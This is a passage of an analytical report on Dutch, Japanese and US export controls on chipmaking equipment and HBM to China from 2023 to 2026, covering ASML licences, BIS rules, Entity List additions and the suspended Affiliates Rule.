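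The Dutch minister for foreign trade, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced her country's controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. She published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September, according to the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Schreinemacher said that advance notice would give the affected companies time to adapt, but their customers had the same notice. On the day of the letter, ASML had not yet seen a definition of the "most advanced" machines to be controlled, but it said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it took the term to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. It was right, so any Chinese fab that read the statement knew which machines would need a licence almost six months before the controls took effect.

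The Netherlands published the order in its government gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It covers immersion machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less with an overlay error of at most 1.50 nanometres. It also covers a few kinds of deposition equipment and the thin membranes that protect EUV masks, along with specially designed parts, software and know-how. ASML's older immersion machines stayed outside Dutch control, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

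| Step | Date | Months after the US rule of 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding reached in Washington | 27 January 2023 | 3.7 |
| Dutch announcement | 8 March 2023 | 5.0 |
| Japanese draft | 31 March 2023 | 5.7 |
| Japanese rule takes effect | 23 July 2023 | 9.5 |
| Dutch rule takes effect | 1 September 2023 | 10.8 |
| Second US equipment rule takes effect | 17 November 2023 | 13.3 |
| Last day of licensed NXT:2000i-series shipments to most Chinese customers | 31 December 2023 | 14.8 |
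| Dutch rule extended to the NXT:1970i and 1980i | 7 September 2024 | 23.0 |

The Dutch licence requirement stopped hardly any shipments in its first four months. ASML had applied early, and the Dutch authorities gave it licences to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later machines until the end of the year. In a statement quoted in China Services Info's *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year end* (2023), ASML said its customers knew it was unlikely to receive licences for domestic Chinese buyers from 1 January 2024. Chinese foundries therefore had four more months to import the machines, as Che (2023) reported in *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024*.

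The window closed slightly early for a small number of ASML's Chinese customers. On 1 January 2024, the company disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. One licence evidently covered two models and several buyers, so the ministry's forecast of 24 applications at the outset and 20 a year afterwards is a poor guide to how many machines were involved.

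Eleven months passed between the January understanding and the end of these shipments. The Dutch government took about five months to prepare the order, which took effect about two months after publication. ASML made deliveries under licence for the other four. The order's explanatory note refers to a minimum notice period, but no such procedure explains the four months of licences, which the government chose to grant so that ASML could complete its deliveries.

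The Netherlands restricted immersion lithography machines before the United States did, contrary to the usual picture of allies being slow to copy American controls. BIS left the machines off its list in October 2022 and added them two and a half months after the Dutch rule took effect. Until then, the United States depended on the Dutch government to restrict them.

### The American equipment rule of October 2023

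The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its second equipment rule on 17 October 2023, a year after the first. This time it gave companies a month before most provisions took effect, on 17 November. In the rule, BIS (2023) answered 43 public comments, many of which objected that the United States had acted alone. Companies warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it still expected the arrangement's members to adopt the same controls.

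The rule abolished entry 3B090 and moved most of its definitions into 3B001, the existing entry for production equipment. BIS dropped one of the eleven definitions, which covered tools for depositing thin cobalt layers, after a commenter pointed out that fabs had used such tools for older chips for more than a decade. It added controls on etching, cleaning and heat-treatment machines and on equipment for making EUV masks. It also extended the controls from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo.

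The first part of the new lithography provisions matched the Dutch definition and so covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later machines. The second part covered machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i. A fab that relies on multiple patterning would prefer the newer models, but it can use the older ones with somewhat lower yield.

Listing the NXT:1970i and 1980i would have achieved little by itself, because they are built in the Netherlands and would usually have stayed below the 25 percent threshold for American parts. BIS therefore reduced this *de minimis* threshold to zero for these models, so any controlled American content gave the United States jurisdiction. It did not do the same for the NXT:2000i and later models, which already needed a Dutch export license.

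The zero threshold applied only if the buyer would use the machine to develop or produce advanced chips and the country that first exported it did not have such equipment on its own control list. The explanation BIS published with the rule refers to advanced chips in general, but the binding text refers only to the part of the definition that concerns logic. A Chinese memory maker could therefore apparently still buy an NXT:1980i without an American licence, as long as American parts stayed below the ordinary threshold. After discussions with US officials, ASML said the restriction applied to a limited number of advanced production facilities.

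The second condition exempted Japan. A footnote to the rule notes that Japan had added immersion lithography to its control list on 23 July, and Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* reported that the list covered all immersion machines. Only Nikon and the Dutch company ASML make these machines, so the provision was in practice aimed at ASML. For more than 13 months, Nikon needed the Japanese government's permission to export any immersion machine, while ASML could export an NXT:1980i without the Dutch government's permission. The exemption also meant that the Dutch government could end the American claim by adopting the same control itself.

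Elsewhere BIS relaxed its rules to suit allied companies. It exempted from its 2022 limits on American citizens all employees of companies based in the United States or a closely allied country, unless a company based in China or another embargoed country held a majority stake. An American engineer at ASML or Tokyo Electron could again install or repair their machines in the Chinese fabs covered by those limits. BIS said it did not want to discourage companies from hiring Americans for work that allied governments controlled or might later control. It therefore lifted its restriction on these employees before the allied governments had adopted their own restrictions.

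BIS also promised a presumption of approval where a foreign product outside US jurisdiction could do the same job as the American one. This is fair to American companies, since refusing them a licence only gives the sale to a competitor. But a gap in Dutch or Japanese rules could therefore weaken US controls on American goods.

One provision of the rule, dated 1 January 2026, deletes the text of a temporary licence that was due to expire the day before. The licence let American and allied toolmakers keep sending lightly controlled items to plants in China that make parts for them, while they looked for other suppliers or applied for ordinary licences. Chinese companies could not use it to develop or build their own equipment. The licence gave toolmakers more than 25 months to adjust their supply chains, but no restriction on selling machines to Chinese fabs was postponed to 2026.

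### The Hague takes over two machines

Dutch members of parliament asked what the American claim over Dutch machines meant for the country's sovereignty. ASML struggled to keep up with two licensing systems, according to a Reuters report carried in XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government added machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres to its own export control list, effective the next day. The American rule on these machines had taken effect nearly ten months earlier. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export the NXT:1970i and 1980i, citing the exception in the American rule. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect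 on its finances.

The Dutch control is broader than the American one because it applies to exports anywhere outside the European Union, whatever the buyer makes, but it may be milder in effect. BIS reviewed most applications for China with a presumption of denial, while the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that applications would be decided case by case and that the measure was not a ban. A fab making older chips might therefore still be able to buy an NXT:1980i.

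Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, said technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting such equipment. According to the explanatory note in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the newly listed machines can also help produce chips for advanced military uses. This is compatible with ASML's statement in March 2023 that its less advanced immersion machines served makers of older chips well, since the same model suits fabs making either kind of chip.

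According to the note, the ministry gave only a single day's notice because it had consulted the industry beforehand and wanted to spare it significant harm. The short notice shows that the Dutch government could bring a control into force overnight. The next extension, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), appeared on 15 January 2025 but did not take effect until 1 April.

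### What the purchase figures count

Chinese customers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The research firm TrendForce (2024) put their share of lithography revenue even higher in the second quarter of 2024, at 49 percent.

These shares measure the value of sales rather than the number of machines. They include ordinary DUV machines that no government restricted, and they leave out Nikon's sales and second-hand equipment. China's share also rises when chipmakers elsewhere postpone orders, even if its own purchases stay the same.

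The Hindustan Times also cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. It does not say who made the estimate or whether it covers only immersion machines. That seems more likely, because fabs making older chips also use many dry DUV machines, and 340 would be a low total for both kinds in a country that makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. It is also unclear whether the figure includes Nikon's machines or foreign-owned fabs in China, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude. The figure also does not show how many of the machines are running or how many make advanced chips.

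### Stockpiling, older chips or late deliveries

Stockpiling is one possible explanation for the jump from 15 to 40 percent. Chinese fabs had a strong motive, and from March 2023 they knew fairly precisely what they were about to lose access to. Two other explanations would produce a similar rise. Chinese companies were adding capacity for older chips, and ASML may have been delivering machines that they had ordered long before.

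Late deliveries probably explain part of the rush at the end of 2023. ASML said its licences allowed it to meet its contractual obligations, which implies that customers had already signed for at least some of the machines. Lithography machines take many months to build, so a fab that placed its first order in September could hardly have expected delivery by December. But delivery figures cannot separate backlog from advance buying, because the two overlap. A fab that ordered in February 2023 may well have been reacting to export controls, unlike one that ordered in 2021, yet both machines would count as backlog by the autumn.

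China's share peaked in the months after December 2023, when domestic Chinese customers could expect no more licences for the NXT:2000i series. A last-minute rush for those machines therefore cannot explain the peak, and these customers must have been buying mostly older immersion machines and dry ones. Growth in older chips would explain those purchases, and ASML had said in January 2023 that its business in China was predominantly of this kind. Fear of the next rule would also explain them, since BIS had just shown with the NXT:1970i and 1980i that it was willing to restrict less advanced ASML machines.

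The buyers' identity suggests that government policy played some part in the purchases. The newsletter amuse, which opposes the MATCH Act, reports that the House Select Committee on the CCP found that five American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned companies in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. State-owned companies are better placed than private ones to buy ahead of need because they can tolerate idle machines for longer. But Beijing was also encouraging them to build fabs for older chips, so the increase is consistent with both stockpiling and expansion.

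China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests that the purchases of 2024 did not reflect steady growth alone. The fall is consistent with both stockpiling and the arrival of overdue orders, since either would have left buyers needing less equipment afterwards.

The size of the effect depends heavily on ASML's sales to other customers. Suppose the company sold machines worth 100 in 2024, with 40 going to China and 60 elsewhere. If sales elsewhere were still 60 in 2026, a Chinese share of 20 percent would mean that China was buying 15, which is 25 less than in 2024. If sales elsewhere had doubled to 120, the same share would mean that China was buying 30, or 10 less than in 2024. On these assumptions, between a quarter and five-eighths of China's 2024 purchases were exceptional, including late deliveries as well as advance buying. The comparison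 is also rough because the 2026 figure includes income from servicing, and because tighter controls after 2024 may have prevented some sales that Chinese fabs still wanted.

Advance buying was therefore probably substantial, but the figures don't support the common claim that stockpiling accounts for China's rise from 15 to 40 percent. The reason for a purchase matters less for how the machine could eventually be used, because a fab that bought an NXT:1980i for car chips in 2024 can use it for AI processors later if its owner acquires the rest of the process.

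If the Chinese fleet has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to an estimated 340 machines, then most of it arrived after the Dutch rule on the NXT:2000i series was in full effect. Those later machines must have been largely models that the rule did not cover or that the Dutch government was still willing to license. The four months of licensed shipments in late 2023, which drew most of the attention at the time, would have let through fewer machines, though they included ASML's best immersion models.

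## The rule of December 2024: months of drafts, then new limits with exemptions

By mid-2024 Chinese fabs were mostly buying machines that no government had restricted, and American toolmakers could still supply some restricted types from factories abroad. BIS was drafting a third major equipment rule to narrow both gaps. In July officials expected to publish it in August, but BIS released it on 2 December.

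### From the July threat to the December release

Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, had visited the Netherlands and Japan to seek a broader version of their 2023 understanding with Washington, according to Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China*. Bloomberg reported in mid-July, according to Quartz, that American officials had also warned both governments that the United States might apply the foreign direct product rule to companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML unless the two countries tightened their own controls.

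The threat lost much of its force within two weeks. On 31 July Reuters described a draft that exempted Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than 30 other countries, in a story RTÉ ran as *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. The draft would have blocked shipments from places such as Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia to about half a dozen of China's most advanced fabs, and would have put about 120 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. ASML's shares rose 6.5 percent that morning and Tokyo Electron's closed 7.4 percent higher. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported that the plans could still change. But the allies now had reason to think they could refuse without penalty.

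The rule had not appeared by the end of August. In early September, BIS published a smaller rule on quantum computing, chipmaking machinery and the most advanced transistors, Domino Theory reported. Its title described the controls as consistent with those of international partners. BIS could evidently finish a rule when allies had already adopted the same controls, which suggests that disagreement delayed the larger rule more than limited drafting capacity did.

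BIS had published its first two equipment rules in October 2022 and October 2023, but October 2024 also passed without a new one. Fortnam (2024), in *New controls to deter China’s chip advancements include extraterritorial measures*, called the eventual release a long-awaited annual update. It came about six weeks late by that informal October schedule and about three months after the August target.

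The fullest account of what caused the delays is *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024), a Bloomberg story published five days before the rule's release. Hawkins attributes them to months of deliberation among American officials, negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands, and intense lobbying by American toolmakers. The rule's timing and contents had changed several times, but Hawkins does not say which cause led to which missed date.

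Much of the lobbying was about which companies to list. Officials had considered adding six suppliers to Huawei, the Chinese technology company that designs the country's leading AI chips, to the Entity List. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA argued for months that if the United States listed such companies without its allies, their orders would go to Tokyo Electron and ASML. The listing procedure may also have slowed the decision. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change the terms of its listing.

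The talks with allies produced little. Hawkins reported that the Japanese and Dutch governments saw the July threat as overreach and had little interest in aligning with an administration that was about to leave office. Waiting until after the November election weakened the American position, because both governments could expect to negotiate anew with Donald Trump's officials within weeks.

The draft became stricter in some ways over these months. The number of listings grew from about 120 to 140, and South Korea lost its exemption. But the final rule sanctioned fewer of the key Chinese companies than had been proposed, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, and investors had expected something harsher. When Bloomberg described the nearly final version, Tokyo Electron's shares rose as much as 10 percent and those of Kokusai Electric, another Japanese toolmaker, rose 23 percent.

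### New machines on two lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 24 types of equipment and three types of software in its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It divided the equipment between two lists with very different effects.

The first is the existing entry 3B001, for machines that BIS considers useful only or specifically for advanced chips. A seller needs a licence to send these to any buyer in China. Several of the additions concern memory. One covers machines that etch the holes for the vertical connections in HBM, if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and the machine removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute. Another covers machines that deposit insulators in features more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. Designers plan to use such features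 in three-dimensional DRAM.

The second list consists mainly of a new entry, 3B993, which covers machines that can help make advanced chips but that ordinary fabs also use. BIS therefore restricted them for particular buyers rather than for all of China. The additions include inspection tools that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less. Others measure the shape of a wafer or the alignment of its layers, measurements that a fab needs for multiple patterning. BIS also restricted know-how that would increase the number of wafers a controlled DUV machine can process per hour by more than 1 percent.

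The computational lithography software serves the same purpose. It adjusts the pattern on a mask to compensate for the way light blurs it. Earlier controls covered only versions for EUV, but the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that other versions could help a DUV machine print features smaller than 40 nanometres and help split a dense pattern across several masks. CSIS reports that officials expected the measures against multiple patterning to work best once allies adopted them too, which the allies had not agreed to do.

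The new rule relaxed controls on some machines. BIS moved seven kinds of equipment from the country-wide entry to 3B993, including certain etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools and the less advanced immersion DUV machines. An American company could now sell its tools of these kinds to an unlisted Chinese fab without a licence if it knew that the fab made only older chips. BIS explained that such fabs already used these tools routinely.

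BIS also changed the definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition covered memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, so a manufacturer could pack memory more densely without crossing the limit by redesigning the cell or stacking dies. The new one covers memory with a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. It covers HBM because the density of a stack is the combined capacity of all its layers divided by the area the stack occupies on the board. BIS said the change was meant to prevent future workarounds, not to alter which fabs the control affected at the time.

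### The control on HBM

Earlier controls had not covered HBM, the memory used in AI chips, so Chinese companies could buy it in bulk from abroad for almost 26 months after the first controls on those chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. CSIS names Samsung as Huawei's most notable supplier. It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

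The new control uses one number:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

An HBM stack needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and every stack in production at the time exceeded that. Nvidia's H100, for example, moves 3,350 gigabytes a second through five stacks, or 670 each. If a stack covers about 110 square millimetres, its density is about 6. BIS divided bandwidth by area so that a designer could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

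License applications face a presumption of denial for Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, and a presumption of approval for foreign companies' operations in China. An existing foreign direct product rule for AI chips extends the control to Samsung and SK Hynix, because they make their memory with American equipment.

A stack with a density below 3.3 can qualify for a licence exception. According to CSIS, this allows HBM2, which dates from 2016, and excludes every later generation. The memory must go straight to the site that packages it with a processor, and the finished product must stay below the AI-chip thresholds. If the packaging company is Chinese, it must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the stacks. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent halts further shipments until the exporter resolves it.

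The HBM control does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor, because BIS classifies that package by its processing power. Processors below the AI-chip thresholds, which at the time included Nvidia's H20, could therefore still enter China with their memory attached.

### One machine from Malaysia, South Korea and Japan

The rule's biggest legal change was to extend US jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment through two foreign direct product rules. One applies to machines on the country-wide list that are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other applies to a much longer list of equipment, but only if a company with a "Footnote 5" designation on the Entity List is involved in the sale. BIS gave that designation to 16 organisations, including SMIC, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and several chipmakers linked to Huawei.

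Suppose Lam Research's factory in Malaysia builds an etching machine of a type on the country-wide list, and Lam sells it to a Chinese fab that makes older chips. Less than 25 percent of the machine's value comes from controlled American parts, so before December 2024 Lam usually would not have needed an American licence. But the machine contains a control chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses American equipment, and under the new rule that chip alone gives the United States jurisdiction. Lam knows the machine is going to China and Malaysia has no exemption, so Lam needs a licence. BIS would consider the application case by case because the Chinese fab makes older chips, but would normally presume denial for an advanced fab.

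Now suppose Tokyo Electron makes a similar machine in Japan, with the same chip inside, and ships it from there. The machine meets the same technical conditions, but BIS exempts exporters located in 33 named countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, unless they have a parent company in China or another embargoed country. Tokyo Electron needs no American licence and has to satisfy only the Japanese government. The exemption depends on the exporter's location, not its nationality, so Tokyo Electron would lose it if it shipped the machine from Malaysia.

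A South Korean company shipping from home would need an American licence, because South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries. The company could gain an exemption if South Korea put the machine on its own control list and reviewed licence applications under the same policy as BIS.

The Footnote 5 rule leads to similar results for equipment on the buyer-based list, such as an advanced inspection tool.

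| Shipped from | Etching machine on the country-wide list, to any Chinese fab | Inspection tool on the buyer-based list, to SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | American licence needed | American licence needed |
| South Korea | Needed, unless South Korea adopts an equivalent control | Needed, unless South Korea adopts an equivalent control |
| Japan or the Netherlands | No American licence needed | No American licence needed |

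The regulation has one exemption for exports from countries it names, including Japan and the Netherlands, and another for exports from countries with equivalent controls. A company needs only one of them, so Japan and the Netherlands did not have to match any of the 24 new controls. CSIS instead describes the exemption for Dutch and Japanese exports as conditional on equivalent controls at home. BIS justified the list of named countries by saying that their governments belong to international export control arrangements and have the authority to restrict the equipment, which does not mean they had used that authority.

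The country list therefore let the most important foreign suppliers sell, from their home countries, equipment that the rule barred American companies from selling. As it had in 2023, BIS softened the effect on American companies by promising to review certain sales to Footnote 5 companies case by case when an unrestricted foreign machine could do the same job.

The rule did close the route through Malaysia. CSIS had found that American toolmakers greatly expanded production abroad to keep supplying China, and it judged that the new provision ended any doubt about whether US controls applied to such sales. The rule also gave ASML, which had threatened in early 2024 to leave the Netherlands, less reason to move.

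South Korea had an incentive to adopt its own controls, but CSIS thought Seoul might prefer to stay under the American rule to lower the risk of retaliation by Beijing. China retaliated against the December package by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

### Listed companies and missing ones

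BIS added the 140 organisations in a companion rule, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). Most are Chinese toolmakers and their suppliers, including Naura and Piotech, and three are investors that BIS accused of helping China acquire foreign chip companies. Hawkins called the focus on Chinese toolmakers a partial win for American toolmakers. The American companies sell machines to fabs, so a ban on supplying Naura costs them little and may hold back a competitor.

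Ten of the new entries concern Huawei's supply network. They include the toolmaker SiCarrier and the chipmakers SwaySure, SiEn and PST. BIS also listed two SMIC research and development companies and ended the lenient licensing policy it had applied to SMIC since 2020. It would now review licence applications for everything sent to SMIC's parent company with a presumption of denial, except for items for fabs that use the older 200-millimetre wafers.

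The most prominent omission was the DRAM maker CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), which was trying to develop memory for AI. BIS had cut off imports of HBM without listing the company best placed to replace them. BIS could still restrain CXMT to some extent, because the machines that etch HBM's vertical connections now needed a licence throughout China, and a fab that made memory above the new density limit would come under the end-use control. But CXMT could keep buying most other equipment for ordinary DRAM, and it needs the same equipment to make the dies in an HBM stack.

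The other company that officials had considered and dropped was Shenzhen Pengjin High-Tech, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). The report called Pengjin an equipment maker, but Patel and colleagues had counted it among Huawei's fabs. BIS left Pengjin unlisted but gave a Footnote 5 designation to PXW, the listed chipmaker across the street. Hawkins reported that officials also knew of at least half a dozen Huawei suppliers beyond the six they had discussed, and planned to list only some of the total.

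BIS tried to compensate with eight new "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead with a sale. One applies when a fab for older chips is physically connected to an advanced one. The seller must then treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. This responds directly to SMIC's wafer bridge. Two others concern new customers that share managers with a listed company or order equipment designed for one. These two might catch a company like Pengjin, but the red flag for connected fabs does not apply to fabs on opposite sides of a street.

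BIS tried monitored trade with one listed fab, Wuhan Xinxin. Suppliers may send it less advanced equipment without a licence if they notify BIS 45 days ahead, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. BIS expected 306 advance notices a year for this fab alone. Extending this system to dozens of fabs would require many more staff, and the annual confirmations would still depend on what suppliers could learn inside the fabs.

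BIS defended its selective approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a small number of technologies, and said it wanted to restrict advanced chips without significantly disrupting global supply chains. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, gave another reason in a speech on 7 December, saying she had to be sure that China could not simply buy the same goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe. That is a sound reason not to restrict a machine that Tokyo Electron also sells. It is a weaker reason to leave out CXMT, because only American companies make some of the equipment its fabs need, and the rule restricted SMIC and SwaySure despite the same problem of foreign competition.

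### Five months of notice

Most of the 140 listings took effect on the day of release, but BIS gave companies until 31 December to comply with the restrictions on equipment and HBM, and longer for goods already in transit.

| Provision | Compliance date | Deadline for goods in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions without Footnote 5 | 2 December 2024 | 2 January 2025, if on their way on 2 December |
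| Entity List requirements linked to Footnote 5 | 31 December 2024 | 31 January 2025, if on their way on 2 January |
| New equipment and HBM controls and both product rules | 31 December 2024 | 3 February 2025, if on their way on 6 January |

The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave toolmakers another year, until the end of 2026, to use the temporary licence that let them obtain lightly controlled parts from factories in China. It moved the deadline for public comments from January to mid-March.

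Companies had much less formal notice than informal notice. On 31 July, Reuters reported that the United States planned to restrict about half a dozen leading fabs, and indicated which exporting countries were likely to be affected. A fab that expected to be listed then had 153 days before it lost access to the newly restricted foreign equipment. Chinese toolmakers had about four months to stock up on American parts. Buyers of HBM had less warning of the final terms, but after Bloomberg described the planned control on 27 November, they could still place orders and take delivery before the end of the year.

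BIS also made it easier to use equipment delivered before the deadline. The new in-country rules require no licence to move a machine from a warehouse to a fab in the same country if that fab was the intended user when the machine was exported. A fab could therefore import equipment in the autumn of 2024 and install it months later, when its cleanroom was ready.

Sales figures are only weak evidence of how many buyers did this. China took 49 percent of ASML's lithography revenue in the second quarter of 2024 and about 40 percent over the full year. If revenue had been equal in all four quarters, China's share in the other three would have averaged about 37 percent. These shares show no sign of a second surge after July, although China's purchases could have risen while its share fell if ASML's total sales were growing.

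ASML's sales are also poor evidence of a rush, because its customers had read in July that the Dutch exemption would probably survive and so had little reason to hurry before the American rule. The buyers with the strongest motive wanted HBM, or American-designed etching and inspection tools from factories in Malaysia and Singapore. The five big toolmakers' combined sales to China in 2024, $38 billion, include some of those purchases, but an annual total doesn't show which machines were ordered before the July reports and which ones buyers hurried to import afterwards.

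## The Affiliates Rule: adopted in September 2025 and suspended twice

BIS put 140 organisations on the Entity List in December 2024, but a listed company could get round its listing by setting up another company. Each entry covered only the named organisation and any part of it that was not "legally distinct", such as a branch trading under a different name. A legally separate subsidiary could buy goods that its listed parent could not. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could also buy those goods, unless BIS had listed the office separately or there was information that the goods were meant for the parent.

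BIS ended this practice on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which was published the next day (Federal Register, 2025). In the rule, BIS said that listed companies could create new companies to deceive exporters, and that BIS staff then had to find and list those too. The rule borrows a test that the Treasury Department has long used for financial sanctions.

### The 50 percent test

The rule restricts any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so holdings of 30 percent and 20 percent are enough, as The National Law Review explains.

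A hypothetical Chinese fab, River Chips, makes 40-nanometre chips for cars. Two listed chipmakers, A and B, own 30 and 20 percent of it, and an unlisted city investment fund owns the other half. River Chips orders an American inspection tool that BIS restricts only for particular buyers. Under the old practice, the seller needed no licence, because River Chips is not on the list and the seller knows the fab makes only older chips. Under the Affiliates Rule, the seller needs one, because A and B together own 50 percent. BIS then applies the stricter of the two owners' terms. If it presumes denial for B and reviews sales to A case by case, it presumes denial for River Chips, even though B has the smaller stake.

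If River Chips buys half of a second fab, the rule covers that fab too, because BIS treats River Chips as if it were listed and half ownership is enough. BIS doesn't multiply the stakes, which would give A and B an indirect interest of only 25 percent.

If B sells one percentage point of River Chips to the city fund, the listed holdings fall to 49 percent and the licence requirement no longer applies automatically. This is true even if A and B still choose the directors and run the fab, because the rule tests ownership rather than control. BIS tells sellers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign, and it can still add River Chips to the list by name. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

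The rule is much stricter than an end-use control that depends on what the seller should know. A seller that ships to River Chips without a licence breaks the Affiliates Rule even if it didn't know who owned the fab, and not knowing affects only the size of the penalty. A seller that knows a listed company owns part of a buyer must find out how much. If it can't, it must apply for a licence unless an exception is available.

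The rule ought to make enforcement easier, because an outsider can check a share register more easily than the work inside a cleanroom. But ownership records are opaque in some countries, and the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted buyer. Exporters regarded the rule as a "massive compliance headache", according to *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. BIS expected the change to be manageable because companies should already be making the same checks for the Treasury.

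### What the rule adds for chipmaking equipment

The Affiliates Rule covers all goods under US export jurisdiction and applies to affiliates of listed companies from any country. VOV World (2025) mentioned chipmaking equipment as one example of the purchases affected. The country-wide list and the end-use control on advanced fabs already restricted many of the same equipment sales, regardless of who owned the fab.

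The rule therefore mainly affects the less specialised machines, parts and materials that American companies sell to unlisted subsidiaries that make older chips, or claim to. SMIC's wafer bridge shows why these sales matter. If SMIC holds at least half of whichever company owns the unlisted fab at the end of the bridge, the rule places that fab under SMIC's restrictions, and nobody has to establish which wafers crossed it.

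The rule is less certain to cover the fabs that researchers attribute to Huawei. Pengjin, for example, would be covered only if listed companies held at least half of its shares, and other ties to Huawei would not count. The rule also does not help with companies that BIS has chosen not to list, such as CXMT in December 2024.

BIS extended the product rule that covers foreign-made machines sold to Footnote 5 companies such as SMIC. The rule would also cover sales to any buyer at least half owned by listed parties, if one of those owners has the Footnote 5 designation. An American toolmaker shipping from Malaysia to a SMIC subsidiary would therefore need a licence. ASML and Tokyo Electron would not need one when shipping from home, because exporters in the Netherlands and Japan are still exempt. The Affiliates Rule would thus close a gap in American controls on equipment, but it would also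 increase the difference between the restrictions on American companies and those on their allied competitors. BIS expected the changes to its product rules to produce only five more licence applications a year across all goods.

### Six weeks in force, then the Busan truce

The rule was in force for 42 days, from 29 September to 9 November 2025 (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). Some buyers were barely affected, because BIS let goods already in transit arrive until 29 October and a temporary licence let sellers keep supplying joint ventures that had an American or allied partner. BIS suspended the rule before that licence was due to expire around the end of November.

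On 9 October, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, 17 metals used in products such as the magnets of electric vehicles and missiles. The controls covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing had called the Affiliates Rule "extremely egregious", and Bloomberg described the rare-earth controls as a reprisal. Ten days is little time to draft such broad controls, though, so Chinese officials may have prepared them earlier and used the American rule as an occasion to announce them.

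Washington did not at first publicly offer to give up the rule. Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025) reported that in mid-October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested a longer pause in tariffs if China dropped its rare-earth plan. Two weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and Bessent said on television that the United States would suspend the rule for a year in return for China suspending its rare-earth licensing, according to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company.

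The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the other terms. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It would also end its investigations of American chip companies and let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of ordinary chips whose majority owner, Wingtech, was under US sanctions. The Dutch government had tried to take control of Nexperia in September, and China had responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plants.

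BIS carried out the American promise with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which suspended the rule through 9 November 2026 and set it to return automatically the next day. In September 2026, Bessent announced that the two governments would extend the truce by two months to leave time for a bigger deal (The Business Times, *US, China agree to extend trade truce by two months*, 2026). BIS and China's commerce ministry issued matching extensions on 9 November.

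| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule takes effect | |
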